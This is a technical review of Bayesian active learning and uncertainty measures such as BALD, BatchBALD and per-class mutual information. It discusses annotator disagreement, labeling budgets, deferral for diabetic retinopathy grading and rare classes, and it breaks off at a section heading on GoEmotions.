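On the FERPlus faces, an ensemble's epistemic term had a rank correlation of 0.586 with rater disagreement. BALD uses that term to select items to label, so it may select the contested items it is supposed to skip. This is easiest to check on a pool where researchers know which items are ambiguous.

### Clear digits among ambiguous ones

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built such a pool from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image. They mixed the codes of two different digits to make images that people could read either way. Instead of using annotators, they drew several labels for each image at random from the predicted probabilities of existing digit classifiers. They call the combination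 of ordinary and ambiguous digits Dirty-MNIST. For active learning, they used 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones.

Training began with 20 ordinary digits, and each round added the five images with the highest scores, up to 300 in total. A single network that selected images by the entropy of its prediction never exceeded about 50% test accuracy. An ensemble of three networks did better selecting by mutual information than by total entropy, and the gap widened as labels were added. Accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels when images were selected by a third score, which measures how unusual an image's internal features are compared with the training data.

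The weakness of total entropy is easy to miss on an ordinary benchmark, where hardly any images are ambiguous. Almost all of the total entropy is then epistemic, so total entropy and mutual information pick similar images. With only ordinary digits in the pool, the ensemble needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy using mutual information and 185 using total entropy.

This 2021 experiment still clearly shows what BALD is meant to do, but the pool suited the method. To remove unreadable images, Mukhoti and colleagues discarded those on which an ensemble of digit classifiers had high mutual information. Well-trained networks therefore already agreed about the probabilities for the ambiguous digits that remained, as with item A in the first worked example. Real pools of contested comments are not filtered this way. The comparison also left out random selection, which would have done badly because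 only about 5 of the 280 added images would have been ordinary digits.

### Why BALD can still pick contested items

Early in training, the posterior samples contain little information about any item. Under a uniform belief about how annotators split, a yes/no item has a mutual information of 0.279 bits. An item on which all annotators agree scores almost the same, 0.286 bits, if 95% of the posterior samples predict the right answer with certainty and 5% the wrong one, so BALD hardly distinguishes the two. The contested item's score drops to 0.058 bits only after the equivalent of a 5–5 vote. BALD will therefore select some contested items before their scores fall, and a small labeling budget may run out first.

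BALD selects the items with the highest scores, so it also favors those whose scores are too high by chance, and these overestimates are larger with fewer posterior samples. Suppose 60,000 items all have the same small epistemic uncertainty, the samples' predictions for each item are roughly Gaussian, and the errors are independent across items. The highest estimate would be about 11 times the true value with three samples, 4 times with 10, and 1.7 times with 100. Real errors are not independent, because the same networks score every item, but the selection still favors overestimates.

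Choosing several items at once creates a further problem. Retraining after every label is slow, so most systems select the 10 or 50 highest-scoring items in each round. If the pool contains several near-copies of one informative item, they all have high scores, and BALD selects them all.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, put three copies of every MNIST digit in the pool and added slight noise to each copy. With 10 dropout samples and batches of 10, BALD did worse than random selection. They also found that noise in the scores usually helps BALD, probably because it gives near-copies different scores, so fewer of them enter the same batch. More accurate scores can therefore lead to a worse batch unless the method also accounts for duplicates.

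### Scoring a batch as a whole

BatchBALD does this by replacing the sum of the individual scores with the mutual information between all the labels in a batch and the choice of posterior sample. Within one posterior sample, the labels of different items are independent, so their entropies add up. For items x₁ to x_b, the score is

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ H(qₘ(xᵢ))

The first term is the entropy of the whole combination of labels. The probability of each possible combination is the product of its labels' probabilities within each sample, averaged over the samples. The labels are not independent after averaging, because one item's label gives information about which sample is right, and so about the other labels.

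One sample is certain that item B has the first label, and the other is certain that it has the second. If a batch contains two copies of B, BALD gives each copy 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. But the two copies' labels always match, so their joint entropy is only 1 bit, and the BatchBALD score is also 1 bit, the same as for a single copy.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so the method builds one greedily, each time adding the item that raises the score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the result scores at least 63% as much as the best possible batch, because an item never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one. The joint entropy still takes a lot of computation, since ten items with ten classes have 10 billion label combinations. After about four items, the researchers therefore estimate the entropy from 10,000 random combinations.

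On ordinary MNIST with batches of 10, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250. On a harder dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD did not beat random selection even with batches of five, but BatchBALD did.

Neither of these sets has much disagreement, and disagreement weakens the penalty for duplicates. In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in which BatchBALD fills a batch of two by selecting the same point, one with noisy labels, twice.

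Item C from the first worked example shows how this can happen. Its two samples predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and its BALD score is 0.147 bits. Two copies of C have a BatchBALD score of 0.268 bits, so the second copy adds 0.121 bits, 83% as much as the first. BatchBALD would choose the second copy over a different item that adds 0.12 bits.

Ober and colleagues say that BatchBALD conflates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their remedy ignores the labels and uses only the predicted probabilities, which would be certain with unlimited data. For each class c, they compute the matrix C_c of covariances between the items' predicted probabilities across posterior samples, and choose the batch with the highest value of

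Σ_c log det C_c

For two items whose probabilities have variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ, the determinant is v₁v₂(1 − ρ²). It is zero for two copies of the same item, however noisy the labels, so the method avoids exact duplicates. On CIFAR-10, the method was slightly more accurate than BatchBALD when choosing one item at a time. With batches of 10 and 50, it was also more accurate and much faster.

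"Conflate" is a little harsh, though. If two people independently label item C, the second label provides 0.121 bits about which sample is right. The first label on a noisy item provides less of this information, which leaves more for the second to add. A second copy is wasteful if the goal is to cover many kinds of image, but finding out how annotators split may need several votes on the same item, which the determinant rules out. Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't settle which goal matters more, because it has one label per photograph and people agree on most of the photographs.

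### Selection by entropy on hate speech

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, tested active learning on real disagreement. They used about 17,000 social media comments, rated on five-point scales by an average of 3.35 people each. Two raters disagreed 69% of the time about whether a comment was dehumanizing, but only 37% of the time about whether it called for genocide. They also used 20,000 Wikipedia discussion comments rated for toxicity. To simulate annotation, they drew one of a comment's existing ratings at random whenever a method selected that comment for labeling. They scored each method by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of raters' labels.

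Selecting comments by the entropy of the model's prediction did better than random selection on the genocide question but clearly worse on the dehumanizing question. This is consistent with total entropy favoring contested comments, but a test with a single network can't show how BALD would have done.

Baumler and colleagues' alternative, Disagreement Aware Active Learning (DAAL), starts by collecting several ratings for a small random set of comments. From these, it trains a second network to predict the entropy of people's ratings. It then chooses the comment with the largest value of

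|H(q) − Ĥ(x)|

where H(q) is the entropy of the classifier's prediction and Ĥ(x) is the predicted entropy of people's ratings. This resembles the BALD score. Both start from the entropy of the prediction and subtract an estimate of the aleatoric part, but BALD gets that estimate from the posterior samples and DAAL from people. The absolute value is there because an overconfident classifier has less entropy than the ratings, and those comments also need labels.

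On the dehumanizing question, DAAL reached a divergence of 0.225 with about 566 ratings, including those used to train the entropy predictor. The best baseline, random selection with one rating per comment, needed 1,022. But on the Wikipedia comments, selecting comments by entropy and collecting all available ratings for each one took 3% to 10% fewer ratings than DAAL.

Early in training, DAAL mostly chose comments on which the classifier was uncertain but people probably agreed. Later it chose comments on which the classifier was too confident. On the Wikipedia comments, about two thirds of its requests in the second half of training were for more ratings of comments it had already used.

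The rule compares only two entropies, so it can miss a serious error. If the classifier predicts a 90–10 split for a comment on which people split 10–90, both entropies are 0.469 bits and the score is zero. The predicted entropy is also too low when it is based on only a few votes. Three ratings can't have an entropy above 1.58 bits, but a pool of annotators spread evenly over five answers has an entropy of 2.32 bits. A classifier that correctly predicts the even spread would look underconfident, and DAAL would keep requesting labels for the comment. Baumler and colleagues found that five ratings per comment worked best for training the entropy predictor on the Wikipedia data.

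### Choosing whom to ask

When annotators differ consistently, the choice of who labels an item matters as well as the choice of item. If one group splits 90–10 on an item and another splits 10–90, another label from the first group gives the model little information about the second group's answers.

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) give a classifier a separate output, or head, for each annotator, with all the heads sharing the rest of the network. On two datasets, this model estimated uncertainty significantly better than one with a single output. Selecting items by group-level entropy, which combines the predictions of all the heads, worked well on both datasets and came close to the performance of training on all the labels while using 30% of them.

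A model that has to learn each annotator's answers can learn a lot from contested items, because those are the items on which annotators differ. The hate speech result therefore need not conflict with this, even though group-level entropy is high for contested items, which BALD is supposed to skip. If the annotators really differ, disagreement between heads remains after more labels, unlike disagreement between posterior samples.

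*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first chooses an item and then an annotator to label it. One rule for choosing the annotator picks the person whose previously labeled texts are least like the new one. Another picks the person who differs most from the other available annotators. Of the study's three datasets, DICES has by far the most judgments per item, about 73. For DICES, 172 people judged whether a language model's responses in 990 conversations were safe.

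| Items chosen | Annotators chosen | Labels saved | Divergence, average | Divergence, worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | None | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| Most uncertain | All | 0.1% | 0.110 | 0.427 |
| Random | One at random | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Most uncertain | One with least similar texts | 38.2% | 0.098 | 0.447 |
| Random | One least like the others | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

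The fourth column compares predictions with the label distribution for each conversation. The last column compares them with individual annotators' answers and averages the results over the 10% of annotators whose answers the model predicts worst.

Nearly all of the saving came from asking one person at a time instead of collecting all 73 judgments. Choosing that person carefully saved hardly more than choosing at random, but it changed whose views the model learned. Picking the annotator least like the others greatly improved predictions for the worst-served tenth of annotators but increased the average divergence.

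This trade-off is hard to avoid. If a method seeks out people who often dissent, the labels it collects are no longer a random sample of the pool's labels. Late in training, the collected labels had about the right entropy for 64% of conversations when annotators were chosen at random, but for only 17% under the rule that favored unusual annotators. Someone who wants the pool's label distribution should choose annotators at random or correct for how they were chosen.

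The study also repeats the hate speech result with a smaller language model. On the dehumanizing question, methods that chose comments at random saved 50% to 62.5% of the labels, while methods that chose the most uncertain comments saved 3% to 25%. The two groups' final divergences were about the same. The savings depend on which training round happened to score best on validation data, and there were only three runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

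### Three hundred items or one hundred

Suppose a team can pay for 300 labels. It could collect one label for each of 300 items or three for each of 100. Consider a group of items that the model can't tell apart, and let p be the share of annotators who would say "yes" to an item. The model needs the average of p over the group. With n items and k labels per item, the variance of the estimated average is

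Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk)

The second term depends only on the total number of labels, which is 300 under both plans. The first term is smaller with more items. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Group | 300 items, one label each | 100 items, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 for all items | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| p = 0.2 for half, 0.8 for half | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| p = 0 for half, 1 for half | 2.9 | 5.0 |

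When training a classifier to predict how people will answer on new items, collecting one label per item is never worse than collecting the same total number of labels with several per item, since single votes drawn at random have the same expected gradient as soft labels. The two are equally good only when the items are all equally ambiguous. Baumler and colleagues' results agree where a direct comparison is possible. With random selection, one rating per comment needed 12% to 13% fewer ratings than about three per comment to match DAAL on the dehumanizing question and on a similar question about respect.

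Repeated labels are better for other goals, such as telling a group of ambiguous items from a mixture of clear ones, as with the X-rays. With three labels on each of 100 evenly split items, the estimated rate of disagreement between two people would be 50%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. One label per item gives no estimate of this rate. Three labels are still far too few to judge a prediction on a single item. If the pool splits 60–40, the "yes" share among three votes has a standard error of 28 points.

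If each item has one correct answer, repeated labels can correct mistakes. When annotators are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. With 300 annotations, one can therefore label 300 items once, with about 60 errors, or 100 items three times, with about 10 errors. For an item on which only 60% of annotators choose the right answer, a majority of three is right only 64.8% of the time.

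Gruber and colleagues organize this choice around three assumptions of ordinary active learning: every item has one true label, annotators give it without error, and every label costs the same. If only the second assumption fails, a team can remove noise by collecting repeated labels. If the first fails, the target is the label distribution, so training and evaluation need measures that compare distributions, and the selection rule must be able to choose the same item more than once. Gruber and colleagues reject ordinary entropy sampling for such tasks because a high-entropy prediction may be correct. They offer a framework but no tested algorithm. Since real datasets mix legitimate variation with error, a team may need to remove noise and estimate the label distribution at the same time.

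The third assumption also affects the number of labels per item. Finding an item and reading it may cost more than one extra judgment. If preparing an item costs R times as much as a label, the variance formula is lowest, for a fixed total cost, at

k = √[R × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)]

For the middle group in the table, with R = 5, this gives about three labels per item, so the 100-item plan would be close to the best choice, even for estimating the average.

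### Recent experiments with people and models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support different choices for different goals. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods that label an item several times tended to do better than methods that rely on the one annotator judged best. One of its main tests was on news topics, where most articles have a correct answer and extra labels mainly remove mistakes. For work such as medical imaging, where a specialist's time is too expensive for repeated labels, *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) instead uses one label per item and assigns each item to the person expected to make the fewest errors on it.

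When the label distribution is the target, there may be no single right number of annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines how the number of annotators per item affects the trained classifier. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites findings that the point at which extra annotators stop helping depends on whether the goal is to match the distribution or to rank items by uncertainty. It also cites a result that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labeling more items can be better than collecting repeated labels when the budget is large.

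In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested BALD itself on German TikTok comments. Six people judged whether the comments were hostile to immigrants, and they agreed only moderately. The classifiers started with 30 labeled comments and received 50 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. The researchers compared random selection with BALD, total entropy and two methods that favor varied items, using four pretrained networks and ten runs of each.

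None of the methods reliably beat random selection. With human labels, total entropy finished slightly ahead on all four networks, by 0.002 to 0.026 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. With labels from language models, it was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. A language model had already filtered the pool to comments about immigration, which left less for active learning to find, so the result may not hold for an unfiltered pool. BALD's choices did not produce a better classifier, but the test doesn't show whether BALD avoided the contested comments.

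Cheap model labels also affect how to spend a labeling budget. The 530 human labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool of about 26,000 comments for $28, plus $6 for filtering. For three of the four networks, a classifier trained on almost all of these model labels scored higher than one trained on 3,800 human labels. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers weighted the test comments by how much people agreed. That check still scored the classifiers on the label they chose and didn't test whether they could predict the share of people who would choose it.

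The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They gave their answer a probability above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. One likely cause is that a single model labels similar contested comments more consistently than six people do, so its labels reflect less of the disagreement. The human study split its budget between the two plans, with one label on each of 3,800 comments for training and three or six on each of 1,200 for development and testing.

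## Diabetic retinopathy: how mutual information counts rare classes

BALD gives an item the same score whichever labels the posterior samples disagree about. This is a drawback when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, so overlooking a severe case is much worse than sending a healthy person for a second examination. *Not Just How Much, But Where*, by Toure and Stephens, splits mutual information into one part per class, which shows how much of a network's epistemic uncertainty concerns the severe grades.

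### Four grades of eye disease

Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections. They merged the two most severe of the five standard grades because both need urgent referral. Grades 2 and 3 of the resulting four-grade scale require treatment.

| Grade | Share of photographs | Test photographs graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disease) | 70.4% | 98% |
| 1 (mild) | 7.4% | 0% |
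| 2 (moderate) | 16.3% | 56% |
| 3 (severe) | 5.8% | 28% |

The classifier was a Bayesian version of EfficientNet-B4, a standard image network, with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. It made 30 predictions per photograph, each with newly sampled weights. Its accuracy was 79.4% on 7,948 test photographs from patients it had not seen, compared with 70.3% for answering "Grade 0" every time. Of the 1,777 photographs showing disease that required treatment, it graded 655 (37%) as healthy.

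Mutual information did not distinguish these mistakes from correct predictions. For Grade 3 photographs, it averaged 0.024 nats when the network classified the eye as healthy and 0.026 nats when the network predicted the correct grade.

### Mutual information as a sum over classes

Let μₖ be the average probability of class k across the posterior samples, and σₖ² the variance of that probability. Each class adds f(p) = −p ln p to the entropy of a prediction. Near the average, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

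f(p) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(p − μ) + ½ f″(μ)(p − μ)²

The second derivative is −1/μ. Averaging over the samples removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average zero, and turns the squared deviation into σ². The average of f(p) is therefore lower than f(μ) by about σ²/(2μ). Summing over the classes gives the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, which is the mutual information:

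I ≈ Σₖ Cₖ, where Cₖ = σₖ²/(2μₖ)

The result is in nats. It splits by class because entropy is a sum with one term per class. With two labels, it reduces to Jain and Bates's formula, V/[2p(1 − p)].

Item C from the first worked example provides a check on the approximation. Its two samples predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the class averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and both standard deviations are 0.2. The two classes contribute 0.029 and 0.067 nats, for a total of 0.095 nats, or 0.137 bits. The exact value is 0.147 bits.

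On the retinopathy test set, the sum of the contributions ranked photographs almost exactly as mutual information did, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

### Why variance vanishes for improbable classes

A simpler way to score each class is to use the variance alone. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class as a separate yes/no question and measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance of its probability. They also argue that scores for each class are useful when costs differ between classes. For example, if one subtype of a disease requires an expensive treatment, a doctor needs to know how uncertain the model is about that subtype.

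Sale and colleagues give the example of a scan of a patient with several tumors. An ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma, so they suggest that experts label more scans for those two classes only. In an earlier paper, they also let the user weight the classes by importance. With three equally weighted classes, aleatoric uncertainty is highest when the prediction is split evenly. Doubling the weight of one class moves that maximum to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

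The objection from Toure and Stephens is that a probability near zero has little room to vary. Since p is at most 1, p² is never larger than p, so the average of p² is at most μ. Subtracting μ² gives

σ² ≤ μ(1 − μ)

The variance of a class's probability can be as high as 0.25 when the mean is 0.5, but no higher than 0.0099 when the mean is 0.01. The average probability of Grade 3 was about 0.06, which limits its variance to 0.056. Ranking photographs by the variance of the severe grades therefore favors those where the severe grades are fairly probable.

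Dividing by 2μ offsets much of this effect, as these examples show:

| Mean probability | Standard deviation | Variance | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.00125 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The variances in the first two rows differ by a factor of 100, but the contributions differ only by a factor of two. Mutual information still does not favor improbable classes. If the standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the mean, σ = cμ, the contribution is c²μ/2, which is proportional to the mean. In the first and last rows, the standard deviation is half the mean, and the probable class contributes 50 times as much as the improbable one.

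An improbable class can still contribute more than a probable one if its relative spread is large enough. Suppose a model estimates probabilities by counting labels on n similar items. The variance is then about μ(1 − μ)/n, and the contribution is (1 − μ)/(2n). After 100 labels, a class with a mean of 0.01 contributes about 0.005 nats and a class with a mean of 0.5 contributes 0.0025. The relative spread is larger for a class counted once than for one counted 50 times. A neural network may not behave the same way.

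### Rare in the dataset, improbable for an item

The mean in the formula is the probability of a class for one particular photograph, so even a rare class can have a high mean if the photograph shows it clearly. Toure and Stephens often write "rare" both for classes that are uncommon overall and for classes that are improbable for a particular photograph.

In one of their own experiments, they trained networks on four kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, and cut the training examples of one class to 10% of the original number. The mean probability of that class fell from 0.933 to 0.734, evidently on pictures that belonged to it. Its variance rose from 0.0014 to 0.0038, because probabilities near 0.7 have more room to vary than probabilities near 0.9. The class's contribution to mutual information rose more, from 0.0015 to 0.0061 nats. In this test, mutual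 information rose when examples were scarce, as an epistemic measure should.

Mutual information may stay low when a network ignores a class altogether. Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, studied a detector that identifies aircraft in overhead images. One type, the ARJ21, appeared in only 27 training images, and the detector never predicted it. The posterior samples mostly agreed in classifying it as something else. Mutual information between the ARJ21 and the "other" category was only 0.084, compared with 0.387 for two well-represented types that the detector confused. The per-class contribution has the same limitation, because if every sample gives a class a probability of zero, the variance of that probability is also zero.

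Huang and Mayer then showed the detector those 27 images about ten times as often. Its average precision for the ARJ21, a detection score from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.139 on test images. The mutual information, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, also rose from 0.084 to 0.101 as the detector learned the class. The detector still never predicted the Boeing 777, which was not in the repeated images. The paper attributes the original failure to a lack of data, but repeating images adds no new data, so at least part of the problem was that training had made too little use of the existing examples.

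Their proposed warning sign for such classes is the posterior variance of the class's bias, a constant that the network adds to the class's raw score. This variance had a correlation of 0.997 with one divided by the number of training examples in the class, and they acknowledge that simply counting the examples would rank the classes in much the same way.

### When the approximation fails

The Taylor expansion is most accurate when the samples lie close to their mean. Suppose 99 of 100 posterior samples give a class a probability of 0 and one gives it a probability of 1. The mean μ is 0.01, the variance is 0.0099, and the expansion gives a contribution of 0.495 nats. The exact contribution, the average of p ln(p/μ), is 0.046 nats.

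The approximate score can stay close to 0.5 for a very improbable class, while the exact contribution must shrink to zero. Toure and Stephens see this as an advantage, but in such cases the score is no longer a share of the mutual information.

To detect this, they compare the next term of the expansion with the one they keep. If m₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, the ratio of the two terms is

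ρ = |m₃| / (3μσ²)

The ratio ρ is zero when the samples lie symmetrically around their mean, and large when a few samples give a much higher probability than the rest. The paper treats values above 0.3 as a warning. In the example with one dissenting sample in 100, ρ is about 33. For the counting model, when a class appears once in 100 labels, ρ is about 0.6 and the formula overstates the class's contribution by about 17%. Adding the third-order term to the score could make a class's contribution negative, so it is not a safe correction.

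In the retinopathy study, ρ was below 0.3 in at least 94% of photographs for Grades 0 and 1, but in only 82% for Grade 2 and 63% for Grade 3. The approximation was therefore least reliable for Grade 3, the most important grade.

### Different mistakes with the same total

The contributions can differ even when the total is nearly the same. These are the averages for Grade 3 photographs:

| Grade given | Photographs | Mutual information | C₀ | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |
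|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 220 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 3 (correct) | 128 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

Classifying a severe case as healthy is dangerous, while classifying it as moderate still leads to treatment. Toure and Stephens suggest different remedies for the two patterns. When the network predicts "healthy", Grade 2 contributes most, and they recommend more training data on moderate and severe cases. When it predicts "moderate", Grade 0 contributes most, and they recommend improving its ability to distinguish healthy from severe eyes.

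The formula itself would produce much of this pattern. When a prediction is split mainly between two classes, their variances are nearly equal, so dividing each variance by the class's mean probability makes the less probable class contribute more. A network that ranks "healthy" first and "moderate" second will therefore have a high C₂, and one that ranks them in the opposite order will have a high C₀, but the average prediction already shows which class is second.

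### Deferring photographs to a doctor

The main test used a *deferral rule*, under which the network grades some photographs and passes the rest to a doctor. The rule scores each photograph by the larger of C₂ and C₃ and defers those with the highest scores. Among the cases requiring treatment that the network keeps, the *miss rate* is the share it grades as 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens averaged the miss rate over all possible shares of deferred photographs and called the result the selective risk.

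It was 0.285 for their rule, 34.7% lower than the 0.436 for mutual information. It was 0.604 for total entropy and 0.650 for the summed variance of Grades 2 and 3, the worst of the ten rules compared.

The miss rate is an awkward measure, though. Deferring photographs at random leaves it at about 0.37 on average, so mutual information did worse than chance on this measure. This happened because photographs requiring treatment tend to have high uncertainty even when the network grades them correctly. Deferring them removes correct answers from the calculation, so confident mistakes make up a larger share of the rest.

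The number of missed cases gives a different impression. When the network defers 20% of the photographs, the reported rates imply these counts:

| Rule | Photographs kept that require treatment | Miss rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of C₂ and C₃ | 1,293 | 0.302 | about 390 |
| Mutual information | 1,183 | 0.339 | about 401 |
| Total entropy | 1,029 | 0.401 | about 413 |

Without deferral, the network missed 655 cases, and random deferral would leave about 524 missed. If doctors grade the deferred photographs correctly, all three rules reduce misses considerably, and the per-class rule prevents only about 4% more misses than mutual information at the same workload. The gap may be larger at other settings, but the averaged figure of 34.7% overstates the benefit at this setting.

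A footnote in the paper's appendix raises a further doubt about where the advantage comes from. Merging the four grades into "requires treatment" and "does not" and computing ordinary mutual information gave a selective risk of 0.284, the same as the new score's within the margin of error. Toure and Stephens left this rule out of the main comparison because it is not one of their per-class scores and because their calculation failed for probabilities near 0 or 1. Setting 0 × ln 0 to zero, as is usual, should fix the calculation. For this task, defining the labels by the treatment decision worked as well as dividing by the mean and needed no approximation.

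### Where the score did not help

The ranking of the rules changed when the posterior samples came from dropout or from an ensemble of five networks. Lower selective risk is better:

| Score used for deferral | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of C₂ and C₃ | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Total entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
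| Summed variance of Grades 2 and 3 | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| Cross-boundary score | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

With the ensemble, mutual information did better than the per-class rule. With dropout, the per-class rule was no better than mutual information, and total entropy beat both. An older study, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), had chosen total uncertainty because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can both lead to a wrong prediction.

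The cross-boundary score in the last row is high for photographs on which samples that give more probability to a safe grade i give less to a severe grade j. For each such pair of grades, it multiplies √(CᵢCⱼ) by the strength of the negative correlation between the two probabilities, counting a positive correlation as zero. It clearly outperformed the other scores with dropout and the ensemble but was well behind with the Bayesian network.

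Toure and Stephens propose using ρ to choose between their two scores, falling back on the cross-boundary score when ρ is high. This rule would have worked for dropout, where only 22% of photographs passed the check for Grade 3, but not for the ensemble, where 85% passed and the cross-boundary score was still far better.

Using only the contribution of the class where errors do the most harm can also make unfamiliar input harder to detect. In another experiment, a network learned to predict deaths among adults in intensive care and then received records of newborns. Ranking records by the contribution of the "death" class placed a newborn above an adult 74.0% of the time, compared with 80.2% for mutual information and 81.5% for the sum of both classes' contributions. The larger change was in the "survival" class, and nobody could have known that beforehand.

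### Label noise and pretrained networks

Toure and Stephens also tested whether label noise leaks into the epistemic estimate. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones, retrained the networks, and measured both kinds of uncertainty on clean test images. Their *leakage ratio* is the percentage change in the epistemic estimate divided by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. If noise doubles the aleatoric estimate and raises the epistemic one by 5%, the ratio is 0.05.

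Zero is a reasonable target because, in the counting model, the contributions of the K classes add up to (K − 1)/(2n), which depends on the number of labels n but not on how noisy they are.

| Training | Leakage, mutual information | Leakage, sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, from scratch | 0.005 to 0.023 | 0.002 to 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.009 to 0.040 | 0.004 to 0.047 |
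| CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained network | 0.737 to 1.830 | 0.760 to 1.970 |

For networks trained from scratch, label noise had almost no effect on either measure. The sum of contributions did slightly better in nine of ten comparisons, but the effect on both measures was so close to zero that the difference has little practical importance. This agrees with de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, in which average mutual information barely changed with label noise.

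The result was very different with *transfer learning*, which reuses a network trained on other data. The researchers kept a network trained on ImageNet fixed and trained only a small Bayesian classifier on its features. When half the labels were random, mutual information rose about tenfold, from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats. A reader who took mutual information as a measure of missing knowledge would have concluded that the model needed more data, when in fact the labels had become noisier.

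The frozen network was a ResNet-50, while the one trained from scratch had only three small convolutional layers, so this comparison doesn't quite isolate the training method as the cause, although the paper says it does. The paper's appendix also contradicts its claim that none of its three types of Bayesian classifier could compensate for a frozen network. The failing classifier used a *low-rank* posterior, which restricts how the weights can vary together. A classifier without that restriction, on the same frozen features, had a leakage ratio for mutual information of 0.325 at 10% noise and at most 0.145 at higher noise levels. Even the low-rank version did much better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with ratios from 0.052 to 0.373. Whether transfer learning ruins the separation therefore depends on the posterior and the dataset.

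With 100 classes, many have tiny mean probabilities, and dividing by them inflates the sum of contributions. For frozen networks on CIFAR-100, the sum exceeded the exact mutual information by 17% with the low-rank posterior and by 89% with dropout. Toure and Stephens suggest adding only the contributions of the most probable classes in such cases, although this would leave out a severe but improbable diagnosis.

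## Choosing data when some classes are rare: traffic images and GoEmotions

If BALD selects many items from rare classes, the classifier may learn things that would take much longer to learn from randomly selected items, but fewer labels are left for common classes. In two experiments on unbalanced data, BALD helped on traffic photographs but did far worse than random selection on GoEmotions comments.

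### Rare vehicles in traffic photographs

*Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste, 2020) tests BALD on Mio-TCD, a dataset of 500,000 traffic images in 11 classes. Half of the training images show cars and another 20% show only background. The researchers limited the pool to 20,000 images. Their network, pretrained on ImageNet, started with 500 labeled images, and each round added the 100 images with the highest BALD scores, computed from 20 dropout passes.

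They measured each class separately with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of images the network labels "bicycle" that show bicycles) with recall (the share of bicycles the network finds). A network that never answers "bicycle" has an F1 score of 0 for bicycles, even if its overall accuracy is high.

For bicycles and single-unit trucks, two difficult classes with few images, BALD and total entropy both raised the F1 score faster than random selection. BALD's lead was largest early on. Total entropy lowered the F1 score for cars, but BALD did not. The researchers' explanation is that BALD selects images from rare classes early because the network is very uncertain about them. The evidence for this is indirect because it consists of F1 scores rather than counts of the images selected from each class.

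They also ran a more controlled test on CIFAR-100, removing 75% of the images from some of its 100 classes. These are the losses on test images after 10,000 labels, where lower is better:

| Classes reduced | BALD | Random | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.99 | 4.10 | 4.54 |
| 25 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| 50 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 4.60 |

BALD did best in every row. The researchers also conclude that its advantage over random selection grows with the number of rare classes, but the advantage was 0.11, 0.14 and 0.14, which doesn't show a clear trend. A uniform guess over 100 classes would have a loss of 4.61, so none of these networks had learned much, and those trained on data selected by total entropy did about as well as guessing.

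### The collapse on GoEmotions

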